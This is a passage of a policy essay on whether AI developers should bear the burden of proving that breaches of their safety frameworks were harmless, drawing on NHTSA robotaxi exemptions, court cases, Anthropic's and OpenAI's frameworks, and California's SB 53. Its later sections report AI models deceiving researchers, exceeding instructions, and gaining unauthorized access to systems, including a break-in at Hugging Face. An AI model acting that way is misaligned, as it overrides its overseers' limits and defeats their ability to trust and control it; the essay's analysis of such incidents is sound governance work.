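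Developers can fairly say that NHTSA should have answered at least one application in six years. But if NHTSA had approved the Origin promptly, Cruise might have had many more vehicles on the road when its software failed. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report with NHTSA about the crash, which is a reason to be cautious about any exemption that depends on a company's own reports.

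### Zoox's robotaxi

Zoox at first claimed that it needed no exemption and certified that its robotaxi met every standard. NHTSA investigated because it read the standards as requiring hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith on a "reasonable and logical reading" of the rules.

NHTSA and Zoox settled the matter with a different kind of exemption. Section 30114(a) lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for purposes such as research, demonstrations and racing. Only imported vehicles were eligible until April 2025, when the agency began accepting applications for American-made ones. On August 4, 2025, it gave Zoox a demonstration exemption and closed the investigation. NHTSA required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with all the standards. The exemption covered only listed vehicles, and NHTSA prohibited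 Zoox from selling them or charging for rides.

Eighteen days later Zoox applied under Part 555 to carry paying passengers. It relied on the overall-safety ground and asked to be excused from parts of eight standards, which ranged from windshield wipers to brakes and crash protection. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox described the vehicle and its driving system, explained why it thought the car was as safe as a compliant one, and attached nine appendices. NHTSA then asked for more information on the design, the driving system and operations. Zoox claimed confidentiality for parts of this material, so the public saw redacted versions.

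The notice still drew 120 comments. According to the law firm Covington (2026), supporters included Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups, while critics included labor unions.

NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years from July 31, 2026, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It found that the robotaxi was at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately" (*Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, Claims Journal, 2026). That same month, Zoox had recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because they might not detect heavy smoke.

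Most of the conditions concern driving. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists many of them. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars may not carry children under eight without an adult or operate in bad weather. Zoox must file monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, hand over data and video after crashes, and tell NHTSA about major software releases. It must also be able to stop every vehicle if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August, after also obtaining the necessary state and local approvals.

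### What changes when the company asks first

Under Part 555, delay mainly hurts the applicant instead of vehicle owners. The company can't sell anything until NHTSA decides, so it has a strong reason to send complete evidence early. (If the new vehicle is safer than the cars it would replace, the public loses from the delay as well.)

NHTSA can also learn from an exemption while it is in effect. A manufacturer excused from a recall has no further duties, but under Part 555 NHTSA can require reports, restrict where the vehicles go and tighten the terms later. It can end the exemption if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with false information, and any interested person may petition NHTSA to do so. An AI regulator could copy these conditions and the expiry date.

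However, only the permission to manufacture expires after two or three years. Vehicles already built can stay in use for as long as they last, subject to the conditions. If the company applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption is due to end, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides, so a slow decision again favors the company.

The line between asking first and asking afterwards is not always clear. Zoox's robotaxis were already on public roads when NHTSA gave them the demonstration exemption. In July 2026 the agency also adopted an interim rule that allows a Part 555 exemption to cover vehicles built before the grant. This spares a company from scrapping good prototypes, but it also makes it less risky to build a noncompliant fleet before asking for permission, and NHTSA may find it harder to refuse once the fleet is built.

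### The European route for new technology

The European Union has a similar procedure in Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, for technology that is incompatible with existing requirements. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility and provide test results proving at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection. Because equivalence is measured against the requirements the manufacturer wants to avoid, the manufacturer has less room to trade one kind of safety for another than it would under the American overall-safety ground.

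A national authority examines the application, but the European Commission has to authorize the approval. In the meantime, the authority can issue a provisional approval valid in its own country and in any other member state that accepts it. This lets a company start on a small scale without waiting for the Commission. The Commission can cap the number of vehicles, but the approval must last at least 36 months, whereas American law sets a maximum period.

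After the Commission authorizes a new technology, it must take steps to adapt the rules to that technology. NHTSA has no such duty after granting an exemption, and could in principle keep renewing exemptions from a standard that no longer makes sense.

### Whether to loosen the limits

The best argument for loosening Part 555 is that a company shouldn't need to go through a long application process to leave windshield wipers off a vehicle that has no human driver. Nuro waited 476 days from its application to its grant, and Zoox waited 343. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) attributes the slow pace to repeated requests for missing information and to the difficulty of writing one fixed set of terms for software that keeps changing.

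NHTSA's interim guidance is meant to address both problems. It lists the evidence that applicants should send, including crash history, test methods and any outside assessment. It also introduces "operational authorizations", which set the detailed conditions and can be revised by NHTSA without reopening the exemption. The agency can now approve a small service quickly and let it grow. But it plans to discuss the conditions with the applicant before granting an exemption, and the guidance provides for publishing later changes but does not mention public comment on them. A company could win approval for a cautious service in one city, and people elsewhere might have no formal chance to object when it expanded. The guidance is not binding, and NHTSA has asked for comments on it.

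Developers also want a higher cap, because 2,500 vehicles a year is too few to pay for a purpose-built car. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the cap in stages to 100,000, but the Senate did not pass it. A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would raise it to 90,000. That bill would also direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles and let developers remove manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 would give NHTSA one year to decide each exemption request. NHTSA decided Zoox's application within a year but took longer to decide Nuro's. Baker Donelson wrote after the Zoox decision that the efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

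The cap limits how many people a bad decision can hurt, but it also limits what NHTSA can learn. Suppose 2,500 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), or 125 million miles in all. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so robotaxis that were only as safe as average traffic would be involved in about 1.5 deaths a year. The chance of a year with no deaths would be:

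e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

A year without a death would therefore be weak evidence that the robotaxis were safer than average. A fleet ten times as large would provide much clearer evidence, but it would also expose ten times as many people to software that might be worse. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so NHTSA could learn a lot from them before raising the cap. A gradual increase tied to results is therefore more attractive than a jump to 90,000.

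The main argument against loosening is that there is still no federal standard for how well these vehicles must drive. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that developers largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. In July 2026 Morrison complained of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Applying for an exemption is one of the few times a developer has to persuade the federal government of anything before charging passengers.

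That occasion may soon disappear, because NHTSA is rewriting the standards. It has proposed or announced changes to seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption, all but the one on window glass. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the changes are complete. Removing obsolete requirements is more sensible than excusing companies from them every two years. But a new robotaxi that met the revised standards would need no exemption, so NHTSA could not impose conditions like Zoox's on it. The agency would still receive crash reports and could still order recalls. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. If NHTSA removes the old requirements before it issues those standards,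 developers will have less to prove in the meantime than Zoox did.

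## Why the burden should fall on the developer, and the case against

A car maker has to prove that a violation is harmless because Congress worded the recall law that way. Lawmakers could choose differently for AI, and American law has precedents for either choice. People deciding who should bear a burden of proof usually ask who holds the evidence, which mistake would do more harm, what is probably true before anyone produces evidence, and how the rule will change people's behavior.

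### The cost of each mistake

Suppose, using invented figures, that wrongly excusing a deviation costs $50 million, mostly in harm to the public, and wrongly refusing to excuse it costs $2 million, mostly for correcting a model that was fine. Let *h* be the probability that the deviation is harmful.

- Excusing the deviation has an expected cost of *h* × $50 million.
- Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *h*) × $2 million.

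The two are equal when *h* = 2/52, or about 3.8 percent. The regulator should therefore refuse unless the chance of harm is below about 4 percent, which means the developer has to show with about 96 percent confidence that the deviation is harmless. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent, the ordinary civil standard.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. If correcting the deviation meant withdrawing a model that many businesses relied on, and a wrong refusal cost $20 million, the threshold would rise to about 29 percent. A developer can therefore reasonably ask for a more lenient standard when the fix is expensive, although it has a reason to exaggerate the expense. NHTSA can't make this adjustment in recall cases.

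This calculation shows how sure the regulator should be, but not who should produce the evidence. A regulator that knew *h* would reach the same decision whoever carried the burden. Usually it doesn't know *h* and has to start from a presumption. If experience suggests that one in ten deviations of a certain kind is harmful, the regulator should refuse to excuse one without further evidence. To bring the chance of harm below the threshold, the developer needs evidence that is at least 2.8 times as likely if the deviation is harmless as if it is harmful. A lack of complaints was only 1.1 times as likely in the headlamp example, so it is much too weak. But if one in a hundred such deviations is harmful, the regulator should excuse them all unless someone produces evidence of harm.

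The same arithmetic applies to proposals that put the burden on the government. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic was circulating in October. Under the draft, a judge could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. If wrongly leaving such a model in service cost $1 billion and wrongly blocking it cost $50 million, the judge should block it once the chance of harm reached about 5 percent, but "imminent" suggests a much higher probability.

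Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. In the draft's defense, blocking a model is much more drastic than refusing to excuse one deviation, so a mistaken block could cost far more than $50 million.

### Three court cases

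A California jury convicted Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale of robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. Neither had testified, and the prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that their silence was evidence of guilt. State law allowed such comments at the time, but soon after the trial the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in another case that they were unconstitutional.

In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the prosecutor had commented on the defendants' decision not to testify. The Supreme Court rejected the defendants' argument that any constitutional error should lead to an automatic reversal, because some errors are too small to have affected the result. But it required the state, as the "beneficiary of the error", to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the comments had not contributed to the verdict. The state lost despite reasonably strong evidence, because honest jurors might have acquitted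 if they had not heard the comments. The Court added that some rights are so basic to a fair trial that violating them can never be harmless.

Greabe points out in *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited* (2016) that the Court did not explain the legal status of this duty. Courts have kept it anyway, and *Harmless Errors* (2026) still cites *Chapman* as the standard for constitutional errors.

By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden of proving harm on the claimant in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009). Woodrow Sanders said that a bazooka explosion in 1944 had caused the later blindness in his right eye. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused him disability benefits. It had failed to tell him which evidence it would collect and which he had to supply. An appeals court had presumed that this failure harmed him unless the department could show otherwise.

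The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that in ordinary civil and administrative cases, the person challenging a decision must show that an error caused harm, and said that this person is usually at least as able as the other side to explain how. Sanders had never said what else he would have submitted, while the department would have had to prove that no helpful evidence existed anywhere. The Court did allow that experience with which errors usually cause harm may influence later decisions, as long as it does not control them.

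The Benzene case of 1980 was about a limit that the regulator was still trying to set. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but OSHA had no direct evidence of deaths at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that any level of a carcinogen was unsafe unless there was clear proof that it was safe.

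The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices held that OSHA had no power to make industry prove that a safe level existed. Three of them added that OSHA had to show that 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. A fifth justice voted against the limit for a separate reason, that Congress had delegated too much power. Congress can reverse this default, and the opinion cites pesticide law, under which manufacturers must establish that their products are still safe.

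OSHA's burden was lighter than it sounds. The three justices let the agency use cautious assumptions and suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand risk of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion risk. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would kill at most two in 30,000 workers every six years. That is about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, so OSHA could perhaps have made its case with the industry's upper estimate.

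The state carried the burden in *Chapman* because it had caused the error, gained from it, and wanted to keep two people in prison. Sanders carried it because he was the one who knew how the error might have hurt him. OSHA carried it because it wanted to impose a new restriction. An AI developer that claims a violation is harmless looks most like the state in *Chapman*, since it made the model and gains by not fixing the deviation. But the comparison holds only if someone has already shown that the requirement matters. If nobody has, the regulator is more like OSHA.

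### What the developer knows

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for moving the burden of proof to AI developers, and borrows its reasoning from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice over French nuclear tests. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden where irreversible damage was possible, because the party threatening the damage may hold most of the information about it. AI companies seem to fit this description. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls their practices, including how they test their models and manage risks, "often highly opaque".

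The hypothetical developer whose model falsely claimed to have checked facts can read all 30 conversations where this happened, search its logs for similar ones, look for a cause in the training data, and run a corrected version for comparison. A regulator can do little of this without the company's help, and a user who received a false assurance may never find out. Sanders knew what evidence he had about his own eye. Here the developer has the best access to the evidence, so the reasoning that put the burden on Sanders favors putting it on the developer.

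However, the developer's knowledge is limited. It doesn't see what people do with an answer after the conversation ends. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it has no logs from the copies other people run. Many people also use a model through another company's product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that companies that modify someone else's model may disable safety features by accident, or lack the access they need to make it safe.

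*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found a related problem in a trial of safety arguments. A customer who built on a model could make only limited use of the developer's argument, because the customer got the AI without the oversight controls the argument depended on. The paper recommends that developers state the conditions of use under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of railway and car components do. Developers could do the same for claims of harmlessness. The hypothetical developer might show that false assurances are trivial in casual conversation, and state that it has not shown this for a hospital's records system. The hospital's supplier would then have to make its own case.

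The argument from evidence covers every kind of requirement, even rules about style, but it mainly supports a burden of production, because a company can hand over its logs without also having to convince anyone that the violation was harmless. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) favors roughly this division: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims.

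*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes using the burden of persuasion to encourage developers to disclose evidence. A developer that registered its training practices with a public authority would face an ordinary compliance standard. One that did not register would have to show that its model did not cause any reported harm. The paper acknowledges that this would slow development. The proposal would also be harsh where a harm has many possible causes, because an unregistered developer might be unable to prove its innocence. However, a company could avoid that risk by registering, which gives the proposal much of its appeal.

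### Requirements that nobody tied to harm

Many AI requirements never went through the kind of rulemaking that supports NHTSA's presumption of danger. A few employees may have written a rule because it seemed sensible, without measuring what happens when a model breaks it. A model that ignores a rule against flowery language hurts nobody, and making the developer prove that would be silly.

Supporters of a developer's burden can reply that the company chose to adopt the rule. If it told the public that its model would never do something, and won customers or avoided regulation by saying so, it has conceded that breaches matter. The strength of this concession depends on the reason the company gave for the rule. If its safety framework requires a safeguard against biological weapons and that safeguard fails, the company's own analysis supports a presumption of danger, perhaps better than the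 1970 debate supports the 0.7 g limit for seat belts. The same is true of an absolute prohibition in a behaviour specification, but not of advice about tone.

Regulators could also base presumptions on experience, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Shinseki*. If one in ten recorded breaches of honesty rules had led to real losses, and recorded breaches of tone rules almost never had, regulators could start from those rates and apply the error-cost rule. Collecting enough records would probably take years, and companies would have to report even the breaches they thought were harmless.

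The Benzene case suggests a further objection. A regulator that makes a company prove every breach of its own specification harmless has in effect turned the specification into law without showing that the forbidden conduct is risky. Legislators may decide to do this, as they did with pesticides, but a regulator should be more hesitant to do so without clear authority from them.

### Vague and conflicting rules

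It is clear that 230.1 candela is more than 125, but AI rules are often less definite. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this objection to proposals for a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Without a clear definition, Lorica is not sure what a ban would prohibit, including whether it would cover a company that used a coding agent to improve its training process. Lorica is openly cautious about new regulation, but the question is fair.

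Vagueness in a rule mainly makes it harder to tell whether the model broke it, a question that comes before harmlessness. A developer who claims that a deviation was harmless has already admitted the deviation. If the parties disagree about whether the model broke the rule, the regulator should have to show that it did. Otherwise the developer might have to prove that something was harmless when it was never a breach.

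Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. By the same reasoning, once a breach is clear, a developer that wrote a vague rule should not benefit from doubt about what the rule was meant to prevent. This reasoning applies to behaviour specifications and safety frameworks, but not to a vague statute, because the developer did not choose its wording.

Conflicts between rules are harder to deal with. Suppose a behaviour specification requires a model to be honest about its instructions and also to keep a business customer's instructions confidential. A model that follows one rule will sometimes break the other. The developer can fairly defend the breach by pointing to a ranking of the two rules, provided it wrote the ranking before anyone discovered the breach. If it never ranked them, it has no good defence, and the regulator learns little about the model by counting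 breaches of either rule.

### Writing less and looking less

Justice Souter dissented in *Shinseki* partly because making the department prove harmlessness gives it "a strong incentive to comply" with its duty to inform veterans, as he writes in the copy of the opinion on FindLaw. But Congress wrote that duty and the department could not change it, just as Tesla could not raise the headlamp limit. An AI developer can rewrite its behaviour specification whenever it likes. If precise rules expose it to a burden it may not meet, it has a reason to replace "never claim to have checked a fact when you have not" with "aim to be accurate".

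This is a serious objection to a heavy burden for behaviour specifications. It is weaker for safety frameworks if the law prescribes what they must cover, and it does not apply to requirements that a regulator writes. One reply is that customers and journalists might notice if a company weakened its rules, but they would see no change if the company left a rule out of the first version.

The developer can also stop looking for deviations, and this problem affects legal requirements too. Suppose a test would reveal a deviation that costs $2 million to correct, and an outsider has a 10 percent chance of finding it if the developer doesn't run the test. If the only consequence is having to correct it, running the test costs the developer $2 million and not running it costs $200,000 on average. Testing becomes the cheaper choice only if the developer would also pay a penalty of more than $18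 million when an outsider finds the deviation first. (These figures are invented, and they leave out lawsuits and the company's own wish to sell a good product.)

A lighter burden for companies that report their own deviations would reduce the penalty needed. If the developer had a 50% chance of being excused when it reported its own deviation, and no chance otherwise, testing would cost it $1 million on average and a penalty above $8 million would be enough. The regulator would excuse a few more harmful deviations but would hear about many more of them.

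Another way to keep developers looking is to treat a failure to look as a fault in itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that developers have a duty to act on their safety logs and risk assessments. It compares them to tugboat operators, who had to follow weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of industry custom. Developers should also be held responsible for skipping a readily available test, because a duty to act only on existing logs would encourage companies to keep fewer of them. This follows the same logic as the tugboat rule, under which operators could not escape liability by leaving the radio off the boat.

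### How much a developer can prove

Some writers on AI governance want developers to prove far more than the harmlessness of one deviation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a training run should not go ahead unless regulators can be assured that its risks are low enough. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understood their potential harms, including any threat to human existence. If regulators took "fully" literally, no developer could meet this burden, and the rule would amount to a ban. In *Shinseki*, the Supreme Court warned against an evidentiary barrier "so high that it could never be surmounted".

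Proving a violation harmless requires much less than proving the model safe in every way. The developer has to compare what the model did with what a compliant model would have done, much as NHTSA compared faulty seat belts with sound ones. People who reject a general duty to prove AI safe can therefore still accept this narrower duty.

Critics may also worry about the kind of proof developers would offer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would require developers to demonstrate safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain how they had followed their safety frameworks, including the more subjective parts, and expected that writing out the argument would help outsiders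 find its weak points.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support safety cases but criticize how AI researchers have adapted them. In their view, the AI versions mostly argue that a system is safe because the developer found no problems when it was ready for release. Aerospace engineers also test engines, but they rely mainly on decisions made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Without such decisions behind it, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company had already decided. Feakins and colleagues also report a more basic criticism from Greenblatt, who thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of building a case.

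Greenblatt's worry also applies to harmlessness claims. A company that has to persuade a regulator will look for evidence that helps it, and Tesla's choice of one scenario out of eight is an example. But the company has the same motive if the regulator carries the burden, and then it can keep quiet.

The burden of persuasion also does little good if the regulator can't tell a good argument from a bad one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that governments would have to build the capacity to evaluate developers' claims. NHTSA's staff could see that Daimler's explanation for its failed barrier test was physically implausible. An AI regulator without comparable staff would probably excuse any company that submitted a well-written argument, no matter who bore the burden.

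A competent regulator would want to know why the model broke the rule. Suppose the hypothetical developer found that its model falsely claimed to have checked facts only when a search tool timed out, and that this never happened in its medical products. That would be a much better case that the violation was harmless than reading 30 conversations and finding nothing serious.

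## How developers' claims of immateriality are treated now

AI developers already claim that their violations were harmless, and they mostly judge those claims themselves. In the clearest example, from October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had missed some requirements of its own Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that none of the misses mattered much. More recently, OpenAI has denied breaking its framework in one case and held back a model in another. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to follow their published frameworks, and the European Union has its own rules.

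### Anthropic's late evaluations

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and reviewed its compliance about a year later. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists the shortfalls the company found and explains why it thought each posed "minimal risk".

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| It finished a set of evaluations three days late | It used the three days to improve the evaluations |
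| It was unclear how and where it should record changes to its placeholder evaluations | The evaluations it ran instead were more accurate |
| Some evaluations may have understated what the model could do | The results were still "sufficiently far from the thresholds" |

The claim about the delay is plausible, but the explanation does not quite address why the delay would matter. The three days matter only if the model might already have been dangerous, and better evaluations afterward would not have protected anyone during that time.

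The third shortfall is more serious. Anthropic had not always used standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these would have made only a slight difference, but they can make a large one. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of independent attempts at a task will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time. Anthropic's reassurance also depended on evaluation results that it had just said might be too low. It could still have been right if the margin was wide, but the announcement doesn't give the margin.

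Anthropic found the shortfalls, assessed them and accepted its own assessment, whereas NHTSA would have asked for the data. But Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls and its assessment voluntarily, and outsiders would probably never have noticed a three-day delay.

Anthropic concluded, among other things, that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies. That may be sensible for a new policy whose drafters could not foresee every problem, but flexibility also makes later shortfalls less likely to count as breaches.

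The policy has changed a good deal since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for published risk reports and external review of them, so an outside reviewer might now check a similar claim. Anthropic has also reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and said it planned to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on a review.

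### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Fortune (2026) reported that month that the framework requires special safeguards for models labeled as a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken California's new AI law.

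OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". According to the safety report, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

OpenAI denied that there was any deviation, rather than claiming that a deviation was harmless. Denial is the better position for a company that can defend it, because the company then doesn't have to justify a deviation.

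The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the introduction of the safety report, where OpenAI says it is activating the safeguards associated with the High label. The same introduction says the model can take on "long-running tasks", which seems to conflict with the claim that it lacks long-range autonomy, although a long task under a user's supervision is not the same as working alone. In OpenAI's favor, it had labeled the model High without being sure that it had to. If critics use every precautionary label against the developer that applied it, developers will be slower to apply one.

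No one had the authority to tell OpenAI whether its reading of its Preparedness Framework was right. NHTSA could investigate when it disagreed with Zoox's reading of the vehicle standards, but no agency has the job of interpreting OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project cites former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler's view that companies should not judge their own compliance, and adds that they also write the standards.

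The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models used at scale inside the company.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company responded to the break-in by pausing some of its training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. These steps may have mattered more than a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its framework, but they left that question open, so the next outsider who alleges a breach will have no decision to cite.

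### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. It did not try to excuse the model's behavior. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for further directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing.

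Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss. A company that wanted to release the model could have used that to argue that the deception was harmless, perhaps because it was rare or because users could watch for it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by NPR, also mentions that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a benefit that OpenAI decided it had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

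This shows that a developer can treat a shortfall as decisive without a regulator's order, but it is weaker evidence that developers usually will. OpenAI already had a strong model to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. It was also under unusual pressure. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day.

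Outsiders also could not check the decision. Jain called the bar "extremely high", but only OpenAI can see it, so OpenAI could lower it without outsiders noticing. A car maker that finds a noncompliance in an unsold car must fix it before selling the car. OpenAI reached the same result, but by choice.

On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The proposal argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". This would leave more of a record, and a developer that had written down in advance why a run was safe would find it harder to decide afterwards that a missed requirement had never mattered.

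### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, tests for them and applies safeguards.

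If a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, only the state Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no special rule about who must prove a breach, so under the ordinary rule the Attorney General, as the party seeking the penalty, has to prove it.

If a developer admits a breach, the Attorney General doesn't have to prove it. The developer can't then escape liability by showing that the breach was harmless, because the duty to comply has no exception for trivial departures. But the penalty depends on the "severity of the violation", so harmlessness can reduce it. If Anthropic's three-day delay happened today under a framework that set a firm date, it would apparently be a violation, though probably one with a small penalty. The Attorney General could also decide not to sue.

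That changes the incentives for a company thinking of publishing a review like Anthropic's. Such a review risked some embarrassment in 2024, but now it could be used in court.

SB 53 does place a heavy burden of proof on developers in its protections for employees who report dangers or violations. If an employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This defense is similar in form to a harmlessness claim, because the developer argues that its improper motive made no difference. The law does not provide for a similar argument about safety frameworks.

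### Statements about compliance

SB 53 forbids large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance with their frameworks. It also forbids all frontier developers, including smaller ones, from making such statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

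These rules apply directly to claims of harmlessness, because a company that announces that a missed safeguard posed minimal risk is making a statement about how it manages risk. If that statement is materially misleading and the company had no reasonable basis for it, making it could be a second violation. The same applies to the general descriptions of safeguards that companies often publish. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research, monitors them during internal use and guards against misuse after release.

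The Attorney General would have to prove that a statement was misleading. The law does not settle who would have to prove good faith, but it would probably be the developer, because courts often put the burden on the party that relies on an exception.

Good faith excuses only a developer's statement about its compliance. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous might help show that it had reasonably believed it was complying, but it would still have violated the framework.

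The legislature weakened these provisions before it passed them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must report each "critical safety incident" to the state, and the amendments limited some categories of these to incidents that cause harm. For instance, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury.

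As a result, the developer is often the only judge of whether an incident was harmless enough to leave unreported. Vehicle law is stricter because manufacturers must report even noncompliances they consider trivial.

A developer can also change the framework. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't require a regulator to approve the change. The change would not excuse an earlier breach, but the company can drop a requirement it finds inconvenient so that the same conduct no longer breaches the framework.

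OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, including those under the EU AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. This is reasonable in itself, since a company should be free to promise more than the minimum. But OpenAI could argue that only the first is binding, and that breaking the Preparedness Framework is a private matter. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might well decide that both documents qualify.

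### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

As the plaintiff in a civil case, California must show by a preponderance of the evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. Tesla, by contrast, had to persuade NHTSA that its headlamps were harmless.

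California can demand OpenAI's records before trial, which should reduce the company's advantage in knowing what happened. OpenAI would then have to produce much of the evidence, but California would still bear the burden of persuasion.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act closely follows California's law.

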